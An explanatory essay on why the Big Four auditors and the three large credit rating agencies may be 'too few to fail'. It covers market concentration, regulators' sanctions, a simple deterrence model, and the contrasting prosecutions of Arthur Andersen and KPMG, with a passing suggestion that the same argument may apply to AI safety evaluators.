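# Audit and rating firms that regulators cannot afford to close, and the lesson for AI evaluators

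## What auditors and rating agencies do, and why so few firms do it

Auditors and credit rating agencies are private firms that examine and judge the finances of other organisations. An auditor checks a company's accounts, and a rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Both are gatekeeper firms because investors and lenders rely on their approval, and sometimes need it by law, before they commit money. Four networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) audit nearly all of the largest listed companies, and three agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) issue most of the world's credit ratings. Because so few firms can do this work, some writers on regulation argue that governments cannot risk closing any of them, and therefore avoid punishments that might force one to close. The same argument may apply to the few organisations that test AI systems for safety.

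### Two kinds of opinion, and who pays for them

A company's managers prepare its annual accounts, and they often have reasons to make the year look better than it was. The auditor's job is to catch them if they do. Its staff work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, test samples of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and challenge the managers' estimates, such as the value of a building. The auditor then signs a short statement, called the audit opinion, on whether the accounts give a fair picture. The opinion is not a guarantee, because auditors work from samples and a careful fraud can get past them.

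A credit rating is a forecast. The Congressional Research Service, in *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010), describes it as an opinion on the risk that a borrower will fail to make promised payments of interest or principal. Agencies usually give ratings as letters, with AAA the safest. They rate companies, cities and national governments, as well as the pools of mortgages and other loans that banks package into bonds. Some highly rated bonds will default even if every rating was sound when the agency gave it, so a bad rating is generally harder to prove than a bad audit.

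In both trades, the organisation being examined usually chooses and pays its examiner. The economics consultancy Oxera pointed out in *Four-ever?* (2018) that investors are the true customers of an audit, but the company buys it. An auditor who presses the managers hard may lose the next contract. Rating agencies originally charged investors, as John Moody did when he sold manuals of bond ratings at the start of the twentieth century. By the 1970s, the three large agencies had switched to charging borrowers and publishing their ratings for free. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible reasons, including fast photocopiers, which made it easy to read a manual without paying, and the growing number of borrowers who needed a rating before regulated institutions would buy their bonds.

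A staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets and credit rating agencies, describes the resulting conflict of interest, in which an agency may give a higher rating than the facts warrant to keep the client (SEC, 2025). Charging investors instead does not remove the conflict, because an influential subscriber may already hold the bond and gain from an upgrade, or may be about to buy it and gain from a low rating, which brings a higher yield.

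Reputation should counteract this, since an opinion that nobody believes is worth little to the client who bought it. Oxera doubted that this was enough for auditors, because the large firms had continued to do well after serious damage to their reputations. They probably did so partly because a multinational that loses faith in its auditor has only three obvious replacements, all of which have had scandals too.

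### Demand that comes from law and contract

A listed company that is unhappy with its auditor's work can't choose to go without an audit, as customers of most businesses could. In the 1930s, Congress passed laws requiring every American public company to have an independent accountant audit its financial statements, as Ascher recounts in *The Audit Industry* (2008). Listed companies in the UK and the European Union have a similar duty.

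Regulation increased demand for ratings less directly. The SEC's net capital rule governs how much capital securities dealers must hold. When a dealer works out its capital, it subtracts a percentage (a "haircut") of the market value of the securities it owns. In 1975 the SEC allowed a smaller haircut on bonds with an investment-grade rating from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. This gave dealers a reason to prefer bonds rated by an NRSRO, and borrowers a reason to pay for a rating from one.

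Other rule-makers also began to rely on ratings. The Congressional Research Service mentions an SEC rule that limited money market funds to debt with an NRSRO rating, a 1989 statute that barred savings and loan associations from buying bonds below investment grade, and, by some accounts, more than 100 state statutes. Congress later told federal agencies to remove such references from their rules, but insurers still commonly use NRSRO ratings to calculate the capital they must hold against their investments.

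Private contracts also limit which agencies a borrower can practically use. According to the SEC, the investment guidelines of pension plans, endowments and bond funds commonly require ratings from particular agencies, and many have historically named S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Some bond indices include only securities that specified agencies have rated, which affects what the funds tracking those indices buy. If a borrower chose an unknown agency, even a good one, many investors might be unable to buy the bond.

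### How the firms became so few

Auditing was already concentrated in the 1960s. By Ascher's account, eight firms then did roughly 75 to 80 per cent of the audits of US public companies. The firms had grown by following their clients abroad, and then they merged. In 1989 Ernst & Whinney combined with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells with Touche Ross. Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998, which left five firms, and Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four. Mergers that competition authorities allowed removed three of the four firms that disappeared, though Andersen's collapse gets most of the attention.

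In ratings, the SEC's staff decided in 1975 that S&P, Moody's and Fitch were used nationally and so counted as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). They never defined the term or explained how another agency might qualify. The SEC admitted four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, but by 2000 mergers had made all four part of Fitch. The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers thought this informal approach had entrenched the original three. Congress replaced it in 2006 with a formal registration process, and ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024. The new process has had little effect on market share so far. The three large agencies had 98.8% of all outstanding NRSRO ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023.

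### Market shares and the concentration index

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports in its *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) that the Big Four carried out 87% of the audits of FTSE 350 companies (the 350 largest on the London Stock Exchange's main market) in 2024 and earned 98% of the fees. Twenty-nine of those companies changed auditor that year, all from one Big Four firm to another.

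The Big Four's share is higher still among the largest companies. In May 2026 Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 of the FTSE 100, EY audited 22, and other firms audited the remaining three (Bloomberg Tax, *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work*, 2026). For the United States, Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) puts the Big Four's share at about 90% of "large accelerated filers", broadly the companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares. The same survey found 230 firms auditing 6,286 companies registered with the SEC, so the shortage is only of firms that can audit the largest companies.

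Economists often summarize market shares in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add the squares, which gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

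| Market | Shares (%) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five equal firms | 20 each | 5 × 20² = 2,000 |
| Four equal firms | 25 each | 4 × 25² = 2,500 |
| Three equal firms | 33.3 each | 3 × 33.3² = 3,333 |
| FTSE 100 audits, May 2026 | 25, 25, 25, 22, others 3 | about 2,360 |
| NRSRO ratings outstanding, end of 2023 | S&P 50.0, Moody's 31.7, Fitch 12.5, others 5.8 | about 3,670 |
| The same, without government debt | S&P 32.8, Moody's 25.8, Fitch 20.0, others 21.4 | about 2,300 |

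The index rises by more each time a firm leaves. Going from five equal firms to four adds 500 points, and going from four to three adds 833.

The two rating figures depend heavily on what one counts. Government securities made up 76.8% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, and the three large agencies had almost all of them. Smaller agencies do significant business in other categories. A.M. Best had more insurance ratings outstanding than S&P, and in 2023 the Kroll agency (KBRA) rated every new US "conduit" deal that received a rating. A conduit deal is a type of bond backed by a pool of commercial mortgages. The big three still took 91.9% of total NRSRO revenue that year.

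The index also does not reflect the fact that several agencies often rate the same bond, while a company normally has one auditor. If a rating agency closed, many of its clients would still have another rating. If an audit firm closed, all of its clients would have to find a new auditor.

### Why newcomers stay small

A multinational has subsidiaries in dozens of countries and wants one network to audit them all. The Big Four can offer this because each is a loose confederation of separately owned national partnerships with a common brand. According to Ascher, the four together had more than half a million staff and almost $90 billion in revenue by 2007. A rival would have to build or join a comparable network before it won the clients whose fees would pay for it, and restrictions on outside ownership of audit firms make it harder to raise the capital.

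A large client brings high fees but also a risk of ruinous liability. Investors who lose money in a corporate collapse often sue the auditor, which may be the only party with money left. Ascher reported in 2008 that the industry could not get liability insurance after years of very large claims. One failed audit of a giant company could cost a mid-sized firm more than the firm is worth.

A weaker quality record is also a barrier for smaller firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects auditors of listed companies, found serious gaps in the evidence behind 8% of the Big Four audits it reviewed in 2025, as Thomson Reuters reported in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rates at the next two firms, BDO USA and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky,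 so the rates do not describe the average audit, but a board choosing an auditor will still notice them.

UK experience suggests that firms can enter the middle of the market and then stall. Grant Thornton had six FTSE 350 audit clients in both 2013 and 2016, and announced in 2018 that it would leave the market for large audits. Since then, mid-sized firms have done better with smaller listed companies. They had 43 FTSE 250 clients in 2026, up from nine in 2016. Among "public interest entities" (listed companies, banks and insurers), firms outside the Big Four raised their share of audits from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, but still earned only about 9% of the fees. The FRC attributes the remaining gap to the Big Four's scale, deeper expertise and access to investment.

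Even a company willing to hire any of the Big Four may have fewer than four choices, because an auditor must be independent of its client and these firms also sell tax and consulting services. When the British construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, PwC appears to have been the only viable choice to help manage the insolvency, because the other three had active contracts with the company. PwC had earlier advised Carillion and the trustees of its pension scheme.

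The main obstacle for rating agencies is gaining investors' acceptance. The Government Accountability Office, in *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2010), noted that a credible reputation can take years to build, and that contracts and guidelines naming particular agencies keep others out in the meantime. Fixed costs are another obstacle, because an agency needs analysts, models and compliance staff before it sells many ratings. S&P and Moody's each had more than 1,600 analysts and supervisors in 2023, while Egan-Jones, a small US agency, had 20. Rules against conflicts of interest can also be harder for small agencies to meet. An NRSRO may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. A large agency is unlikely ever to reach that limit, but KBRA needed a temporary exemption from it.

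### The regulators and their sanctions

In the United States, the SEC oversees both auditors and rating agencies. It examines every NRSRO each year, but by law it may not regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. It can therefore discipline an agency for ignoring its own procedures but not for a poor forecast. The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002, inspects and disciplines auditors under the SEC's supervision. In the UK, the FRC regulates auditors and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates rating agencies. In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises rating agencies and national authorities supervise auditors.

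Few of these bodies can do much about the number of firms. The FRC has no specific competition powers, and the UK government has shelved its audit reforms, as AB magazine reported in *Fingers in pies*. The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* describes a mild measure for ratings, under which a borrower who plans to hire two or more agencies should consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market.

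What regulators can do is punish. Their powers differ from country to country, but they form a rough ladder:

1. Inspectors write to the firm with findings and recommendations, as SEC staff do after each yearly examination.
2. The regulator issues a public reprimand. In October 2025 the FRC reprimanded KPMG and a former partner over the audit of the retailer N Brown, and fined both, City AM reported.
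3. The regulator fines the firm. The FRC fined PwC £6.5 million over its audit of the failed retailer BHS. Oxera calculated that a group of such fines averaged 0.016% of a Big Four firm's yearly worldwide turnover, although worldwide turnover belongs to a whole network and the fine falls on its UK member.
4. The regulator bans an individual. The lead partner on the BHS audit received a 15-year ban and a £325,000 fine.
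5. The regulator orders the firm to reform its procedures, sometimes with an outside monitor to check that it does.
6. The regulator closes part of the market to the firm. It may impose a new-client ban, under which the firm keeps its existing clients but takes no new ones for a set period, or it may bar a rating agency from certain classes of debt.
7. The regulator suspends or revokes the firm's registration. An auditor without PCAOB registration cannot audit companies listed in the United States.

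A sanction on the sixth rung can last more than a decade, as it has for Egan-Jones, which lost its right to issue NRSRO ratings on government debt and asset-backed securities. *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that when the agency applied to return, the SEC questioned whether it had the financial and managerial resources to do the work. The SEC rejected the application in August 2026, but the agency's other registrations stand, according to an Egan-Jones press release (2026). Egan-Jones had 0.67% of outstanding NRSRO ratings at the end of 2023.

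Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, and regulators do not control that decision. A firm may lose its licence if it is convicted, and a charge alone may scare away its clients. US prosecutors can instead use a deferred prosecution agreement, a milder option in which they file a charge and later drop it if the firm pays, reforms and cooperates. A fine mainly affects the firm's owners. But if a Big Four firm lost its licence, hundreds of large companies would need a new auditor at the same time, and most would have to choose from the other three.

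## The argument that some firms are too few to fail

Revoking a big audit firm's licence would leave hundreds of large companies looking for a new auditor at once, which gives regulators a reason not to do it. Writers who think this reason usually prevails call the largest auditors and rating agencies "too few to fail". The firms also know that regulators have this reason, and may take less care as a result. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss.

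Foer and Ascher wrote *Audit Firms* for the American Antitrust Institute after New York State sued Ernst & Young over its work for Lehman Brothers. They said regulators were generally reluctant to take dramatic action for fear of losing another firm, as had happened with Andersen. They gave no example of a regulator holding back, and their argument combines several claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.

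### Six premises

1. Clients must have the service. This premise would be false if large companies could manage without an audit, or borrowers without a rating. Repealing the legal duty to have an audit probably wouldn't be enough, because most shareholders and lenders would still insist on audited accounts from listed companies, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Auditors* (2011).
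2. Few firms can supply it. To refute this, one would have to show that smaller firms could take over the largest clients soon after a closure. Their share of FTSE 350 audits grew from 3% in 2010 to 13% in 2024, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Strategic Review of Market Remedies* (2026), but hardly any of those clients are in the FTSE 100.
3. A severe sanction may destroy a firm. Clients and staff may leave before the punishment even takes effect. Cases in which large firms survived heavy fines, suspensions or convictions count against this premise.
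4. Losing one firm would do great harm. Some companies might be unable to publish audited accounts on time, and the remaining firms would face less competition. The premise would be in trouble if the clients of a closed firm quickly found competent replacements at similar prices.
5. Regulators therefore hold back. This is a claim about motives as well as actions. It would be false if regulators punished the largest firms as heavily as smaller ones for similar offences. But leniency alone would not prove it, since a regulator may also settle because the evidence is weak or the firm has good lawyers.
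6. Firms know this and take less care. This would be false if partners did not count on leniency, or if they did but worked just as carefully for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. It is probably the hardest premise to test, because beliefs are private and the quality of audits depends on many other things.

The first four premises can be true even if the last two are false. A regulator might accept the damage and punish the firm anyway. Firms might also take less care because they expect leniency, even if the regulator would in fact close them.

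### Too big to fail, too big to jail, and capture

A government treats a bank as too big to fail when it rescues the bank from insolvency, usually with public money. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, model such a rescue as a government buying up the debt of distressed firms. An audit firm that is too few to fail may be financially healthy, and its regulator spares it by not punishing it, which requires no spending. The main problem is the small number of firms rather than their size. If a dozen networks as large as Deloitte could audit a multinational, a regulator could close one of them without much worry. Many writers nevertheless say "too big to fail" when they mean that there are too few auditors.

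Critics of prosecutors use "too big to jail" for large companies, often banks, that settle criminal cases because a conviction might cause job losses or unsettle markets. An audit firm facing criminal charges could be too big to jail and also one of too few to fail. But a company with many competitors can also be too big to jail, and the term does not cover licensing decisions or civil fines, which make up most of an audit regulator's work.

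Tax Research UK's *If there is a need for audit reform it must be the replacement of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) argued that failings in audit "have nothing to do with competition" and blamed the firms' control of their regulator. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues that the industry captured earlier attempts at reform because only the firms had the technical knowledge to say what works.

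A regulator who goes easy on a firm may be captured by the industry, or may be honest and competent but fear that losing the firm would harm the public. A captured regulator would probably be lenient on minor matters too, and would stay lenient if more firms entered the market. A regulator who worries only about losing the firm would impose any fine the firm could survive, ban individual partners, and become tougher as alternatives appeared. Replacing the regulator might cure capture but would not fix the shortage of firms. Both problems can exist at the same time.

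### Cunningham's case for moral hazard in auditing

In *Too Big to Fail* (2006), the law professor Lawrence Cunningham argued that the US government's treatment of the large audit firms could make them careless. He tried to work out how likely another failure was, how much harm it would do, and what the firms could reasonably expect from the government. Others had already made similar arguments, including James Cox of Duke University, who told *The Economist* in 2004 that regulators knew the Big Four were very likely too big to fail, and called this "a huge moral hazard".

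He relied on a model by another law professor, Eric Talley, to estimate the likelihood. Talley imagined the median partner of a large firm, who compares the cost of staying and paying a share of the damages with the cost of leaving for another job. He estimated that a payout of between $454 million and $2.15 billion would make this partner leave and the firm dissolve. He also tried a lower figure, $250 million, based on an actual settlement. He then used past settlements of investors' class actions to estimate the chance that at least one of the four firms would face a payout above the threshold. With a threshold of $500 million, the chance was 2.2% for five lawsuits and 23.2% for twenty.

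Talley called his thresholds very speculative, but they are still useful as a rough guide to premise 3. They suggest that a purely financial penalty has to be enormous before the partners give up. The FRC's £6.5 million fine on PwC over BHS was far smaller. But the model does not cover criminal charges or a loss of clients, and Cunningham pointed out that both had contributed to Andersen's collapse.

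Cunningham thought that smaller firms could not fill the gap if one of the Big Four failed. The Government Accountability Office had simulated a merger of the next five largest firms, which together had 8.6% of the market, and even in the best case the new firm reached only 11.2%. Some clients had no alternative auditor even with four large firms. Sun Microsystems, a computer company, used one of the Big Four as its auditor and the other three for other work.

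The firms could be less sure what to expect from the government. Washington had helped Lockheed and Chrysler in the 1970s, restricted bank rescues in 1991, organised the rescue of a hedge fund in 1998, let Andersen fail in 2002 and settled with KPMG in 2005. Cunningham accepted that one usual reason for rescuing banks, the danger that runs will spread and interrupt lending, does not apply to auditors. But he thought that investors might lose confidence and that clients might leave faster than other firms could take them on. Going from four firms to three would also be worse than going from five to four, so the decision to let Andersen fail was a poor guide to the next one. He concluded that it "would not be irrational" for auditors to expect protection. The whole firm would not have to expect it, since a few people on one audit team could do enough damage.

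This is a good argument that moral hazard could arise, but Cunningham had little evidence that it had. He showed that auditors can control how much risk they take. Among the large firms, the share of audit reports with a qualification (a stated objection or doubt) rose from 4.12% in 1999 to 6.85% in 2002. In 2003 more than 1,460 US public companies changed auditors, in many cases because the auditor found the client too risky or raised its fees. Auditors thus seem to have become more careful around the time the number of large firms fell to four, the opposite of what premise 6 predicts. The lax audits that worried Cunningham dated mostly from the 1990s, when there were five or six large firms. However, all this evidence predates the KPMG settlement, which he feared would change the firms' expectations.

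Cunningham's remedy was compulsory financial statement insurance, under which an insurer covers investors against losses from misstated accounts. He hoped this would lower the barriers to smaller audit firms, so that the government could let a large one fail. The Lords committee heard evidence about a voluntary version, in which the insurer would assess the company and set a price, and auditors would need a good reputation for insurers to hire them. John Connolly, the head of Deloitte in the UK, told the committee that the whole insurance market could not cover the value of a single FTSE 100 company. A policy could cover much less than a company's full value, but investors would then rely on the audit for the rest.

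### The UK regulator's statement in 2010

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) raised the same worry about the firms it regulated. According to a summary in Hamilton (2010), *UK Audit Overseer Says Market Forces Alone Will Not Move Auditor Choice*, the FRC told the Lords committee in October 2010 that the largest firms thought they were too big to fail and believed regulators would be reluctant to take action that might force one out. The FRC was more cautious two months later in its *Response to Green Paper* (2010), a submission to the European Commission, which said there would be a moral hazard problem if firms believed this and acted on it. The FRC added that regulators should not try to preserve the Big Four at any cost.

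The FRC also denied that it was soft on them, and so rejected premise 5. It told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, "We would not moderate our actions to protect a firm from failure." But it was concerned that some people thought otherwise, which made premise 6 a worry.

The denial is weak evidence, because a regulator has good reason to make it whether or not it is true. In its submission to the Commission, the FRC had also predicted that share, bond and lending markets would fall significantly if a Big Four firm failed, and that some of the firm's clients might not find a suitable replacement. A partner who read that could reasonably wonder whether the FRC would ever deliberately cause such a failure.

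The FRC wanted governments to prepare an international contingency plan. Firms would warn regulators of serious problems early, and regulators would try to stop clients and staff from leaving while they investigated. They would then either support the firm or move its clients and staff elsewhere in an orderly way. The FRC recognised that such a plan carries its own moral hazard, so it also called for measures to increase the number of firms that could audit large companies. The Lords committee recommended "living wills", documents that set out in advance how to separate the sound parts of a failing firm from the rest. Firms have more reason to believe they could be closed if there is a plan for closing them smoothly, and less if the plan is to prop them up.

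### Critics of the diagnosis

Michael Power, a professor at the London School of Economics, disputed premise 4. According to Going Concern, an accounting news site, he told a conference that large audit firms were "probably" not systemic in the way banks are, and that a government was unlikely to rescue one. In his view, Andersen's collapse had caused only a short crisis, and a global firm in trouble would break up into its national parts. If Power is right, regulators can risk punishing the firms, and the firms have little reason to expect leniency.

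Going Concern also quoted two writers, Peterson and Kring, who held the opposite view. They argued that each of the largest financial institutions probably has business links with all of the Big Four, so if its current auditor failed, conflict-of-interest rules might leave it with no eligible replacement. Andersen's collapse cannot settle the disagreement, because four large firms were left to take its clients.

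*Does the Audit Industry Represent “Too Few To Fail”?*, a post on the blog Financial Regulation Matters by a specialist in credit rating agencies, raised a more sweeping objection and called the diagnosis flawed. It agreed that auditors are in practice safe from failure but said that "the number of auditors is irrelevant". On this account, governments protect the financial system before the public, and auditors are safe because of their place in that system. The post also argued that neither the companies that pay for audits nor the investors who read them want more firms. As evidence, it cited rules that made large UK companies put their audits out to tender at least every ten years, after which the Big Four still had 99% of the FTSE 100. That result shows how hard it is to bring in new firms, but not that regulators would treat the Big Four the same way if new firms did arrive. A better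 test would be how regulators treat gatekeeper firms in industries with many suppliers.

The argument itself also warrants suspicion because it suits the large firms. Foer and Ascher noted that the Big Four and many of their clients had lobbied for laws to limit auditors' liability, arguing that huge lawsuits might shrink the industry further. The UK government declined to cap liability. The minister, Edward Davey, told the Lords committee that liability improves audit quality.

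### A simple model of deterrence

A small model helps to show when the argument holds. All of its figures are invented.

Suppose that a firm can gain an amount g by skimping on its work. The regulator catches it with probability p and imposes a sanction that costs the firm S. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will do the work properly if

p × S ≥ g

If g is £20 million and p is 0.1, the sanction must be at least £200 million, because 0.1 × £200 million = £20 million.

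The regulator chooses the sanction after catching the firm. Punishment brings a benefit B, such as greater public trust and a warning to others. It also brings a chance, q(S), that the firm will exit, which would do harm D. A regulator who compares the two will impose the sanction only if

B ≥ q(S) × D

Let B be £100 million, and let q(S) be S divided by £1 billion, so each extra £100 million of sanction adds ten percentage points to the chance of exit. If D is £400 million, the regulator will accept up to a 25% chance of exit, since 0.25 × £400 million = £100 million. The largest credible sanction is therefore £250 million. This is more than the £200 million needed, so the firm takes care.

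Now suppose there are fewer firms and D is £1 billion. The regulator will accept only a 10% chance of exit, which limits the sanction to £100 million. The firm's expected penalty is £10 million, half of what it gains by skimping, so the penalty does not deter it.

| Harm from exit (D) | Chance of detection (p) | Sanction needed | Largest credible sanction | Does the firm take care? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
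| £400m | 0.1 | £200m | £250m | Yes |
| £1bn | 0.1 | £200m | £100m | No |
| £1bn | 0.2 | £100m | £100m | Just |
| £500m | 0.1 | £200m | £200m | Just |

In the third row the regulator doubles the chance of detection, perhaps by inspecting more audits. A sanction of £100 million is then just enough, and the regulator is willing to impose it. In the fourth row a living will or a new competitor halves the harm from exit, which is also just enough for deterrence to work. More generally, the largest credible sanction is B × £1 billion ÷ D. The first condition then implies that deterrence works as long as D is no more than p × B × £1 billion ÷ g, which is £500 million with the original figures. Whether a shortage of firms makes them careless therefore also depends on how often the regulator catches them and how much they gain by skimping.

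The model leaves out the partners' own fear of losing the firm. Suppose they would lose a further £1 billion if it closed. A £100 million sanction with a 10% chance of exit would then cost them £200 million on average, and with p at 0.1 the expected penalty is back to £20 million. This may partly explain why auditors became more cautious after Andersen. The model also has only one kind of sanction. Banning or fining an individual partner can deter that person while adding little to the chance that the firm will exit. Cunningham reports that the Government Accountability Office made a similar proposal in 2003, to balance the responsibility of firms with that of individuals.

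### Time inconsistency and the closure of banks

With D at £1 billion, the regulator cannot credibly threaten a £200 million sanction. If the firms believed the threat, they would take care and the regulator would never have to carry it out. But once the regulator had caught a firm, the sanction would bring a benefit of £100 million and a 20% chance of losing £1 billion, an expected harm of £200 million. The regulator would do better by not carrying out the threat, and the firms can work this out beforehand. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to promise but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

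Research on banks has developed this idea furthest. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, discussed it for a regulator dealing with a single bank. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, extended it to several banks that can fail together. In their basic model, two banks each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and run it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks badly, so the regulator may prefer to bail the banks out.

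The banks anticipate this and lend to the same industry, so that if they fail, they fail together and qualify for a rescue. The regulator could discourage them by taking most of the owners' shares during a bailout, but owners left with too small a stake might choose bad projects for their private benefit. In that case the only other deterrent is a threat to liquidate both banks, which the regulator would not want to carry out. When the banks differ in size, the smaller one has the stronger incentive to copy the other's lending. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence that US regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

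Their "too many to fail" problem is much the same as too few to fail, despite the opposite name. A regulator can be strict as long as enough healthy firms remain to take over the work. Healthy banks run out during a crisis, whereas healthy firms that can audit the largest companies are always scarce. The "too many to fail" model also suggests a danger that the simple model above leaves out. If all four audit firms adopted the same bad practice, a regulator could hardly suspend them all, so a firm might feel safer doing what the others did. In 2010 the FRC observed that the major firms used similar methods and sold a virtually identical product, but it did not suggest that they did so to avoid punishment.

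Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2019), in *Bank Capital Forbearance*, come closest to premises 5 and 6. They model a supervisor who can force a weak bank to raise capital but may delay, and they find that banks have less incentive to comply when the supervisor is less credible. The result is theoretical and concerns banks, whose supervisors must also consider the cost to public funds.

One solution is to restrict leniency in advance. Under the US law of 1991, as Cunningham describes it, regulators can make an exception to the limits on bank rescues only with the agreement of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board, and the Treasury Secretary. A similar rule for auditors might require a regulator to revoke a firm's licence after certain offences. The threat would be more believable, but the regulator would have to carry it out even when the other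 firms could not take on the clients. Making a firm's closure less harmful avoids this problem, because a regulator can punish the firm without a binding rule if others can take on its clients.

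## Why US prosecutors charged Andersen and spared KPMG

In March 2002 the US Department of Justice announced a criminal charge against Arthur Andersen, which stopped auditing listed companies less than six months later. In August 2005 the department agreed to drop a charge against KPMG if the firm kept to certain terms, and KPMG is still one of the Big Four. Andersen's collapse is fairly good evidence that a criminal charge can destroy a large audit firm (premise 3). The KPMG settlement is weaker evidence that prosecutors hold back because so few firms are left (premise 5), since they had several other reasons to treat KPMG differently. Many writers nonetheless take the contrast between the two cases as proof that the government no longer dares to punish a large audit firm severely.

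### Enron and the shredding

Enron, a Houston energy company, was Andersen's largest client and bought consulting and internal audit work from it as well as audits. In August 2001 Enron's chief executive resigned unexpectedly, a senior accountant warned of looming accounting scandals, and the SEC opened an informal investigation. The Supreme Court's later opinion, in Justia's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), gives the sequence of events at Andersen that autumn:

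- 9 October: Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".
- 10 October: Michael Odom, a partner, urged 89 employees at a training meeting to follow the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents. If they discarded something under the policy and a lawsuit arrived the next day, he said, "that's great".
- 19 October: Enron sent Andersen a copy of a letter in which the SEC asked for information.
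- 23 October: David Duncan, who led the Enron audit team, told its members to comply with the policy. They then destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic documents.
- 9 November: Duncan's secretary told staff to stop shredding, because the SEC had served a subpoena the day before.

Enron filed for bankruptcy within a month. Andersen reported the shredding to the authorities in January 2002 and fired Duncan, who later pleaded guilty.

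In *Statements by Arthur Andersen* (Fox News, 2002), Andersen blamed the destruction of Enron records on a few people, almost all in Houston, and said that senior managers had known nothing about it. The law professor Kathleen Brickey disagreed in *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (2003), writing that partners in Chicago and London also destroyed records and that Duncan himself was part of senior management. In any case, US law holds a firm responsible for crimes that employees at any level commit in the course of their work for it.

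### The decision to charge the whole firm

Andersen already had a record. In 1996 it paid $10.3 million to settle a federal fraud case over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company, under a deferred prosecution agreement. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million fine to settle an SEC case over false audit reports on Waste Management, a rubbish collection company, and accepted an injunction against further violations. The SEC also suspended a partner over that case. By then, Brickey writes, Andersen had promoted him to a senior post in risk management, and he had written the document policy that staff cited when they shredded the Enron files.

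Andersen asked for another deferred prosecution agreement and offered to reform under an outside monitor. Brickey reports two main obstacles. Prosecutors wanted the firm itself to admit wrongdoing, and the two sides disagreed about how long it should remain open to prosecution. A guilty plea was even less attractive, because SEC rules would then have barred Andersen from auditing listed companies, and the SEC would not promise a waiver.

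Each side later blamed the other for the failed talks. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, wrote that the department offered a deferral both before and after the indictment and that Andersen refused each time, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. Andersen's trial lawyer said the firm would have accepted terms like those given to the bank Merrill Lynch "in a New York second". Brickey found this hard to reconcile with the negotiations, because Merrill Lynch had to accept responsibility for its employees' acts and Andersen had refused to do so.

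Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson announced the indictment on 14 March. The maximum penalty was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. In the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002), he mentioned the seriousness of the offence, the firm's history, how widespread the wrongdoing was and the need to deter others. A reporter asked whether the firm's destruction would be an appropriate consequence. Thompson replied that it would be unfortunate if anyone could claim to be "too big or too important" to indict. Another reporter asked whether prosecutors had considered the 2,300 public companies that Andersen audited, and he would say only that they had considered a number of factors.

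Andersen had warned prosecutors in a letter that its collapse would have "a severe adverse impact on the accounting profession generally", PBS (2002) reported. They knew the risk and charged the firm anyway, so premise 5 was false in at least this case, when there were still five large firms.

### How much of the collapse the indictment caused

Before the indictment, Andersen had lost few clients but some very large ones. *Arthur Andersen losing its blue-chip stalwarts* (Associated Press, 2002) counted 31 public clients lost between 1 January and 6 March, compared with 23 in the same period of 2001. Merck, Freddie Mac, Delta Air Lines and SunTrust had left or were leaving. Knowledge at Wharton cited a count of 34 on 13 March, the day before the indictment was announced. *More companies back away from auditing firm* (Associated Press, 2002) put the figure above 100 by the start of April. *Company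 Fading From Big 5 Picture* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) counted 722 by Andersen's conviction in mid-June.

| Period in 2002 | Public clients lost | Approximate weekly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January to 6 March | 31 | 3 |
| 13 March to 1 April | at least 66 | more than 20 |
| 2 April to mid-June | about 620 | more than 50 |

The counts come from different compilers, so the rates are rough, but the increase is too large for differing definitions to explain. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95% of a sample of Andersen's clients did not switch auditors until after the indictment. Clients with more press coverage, analysts and institutional shareholders left sooner.

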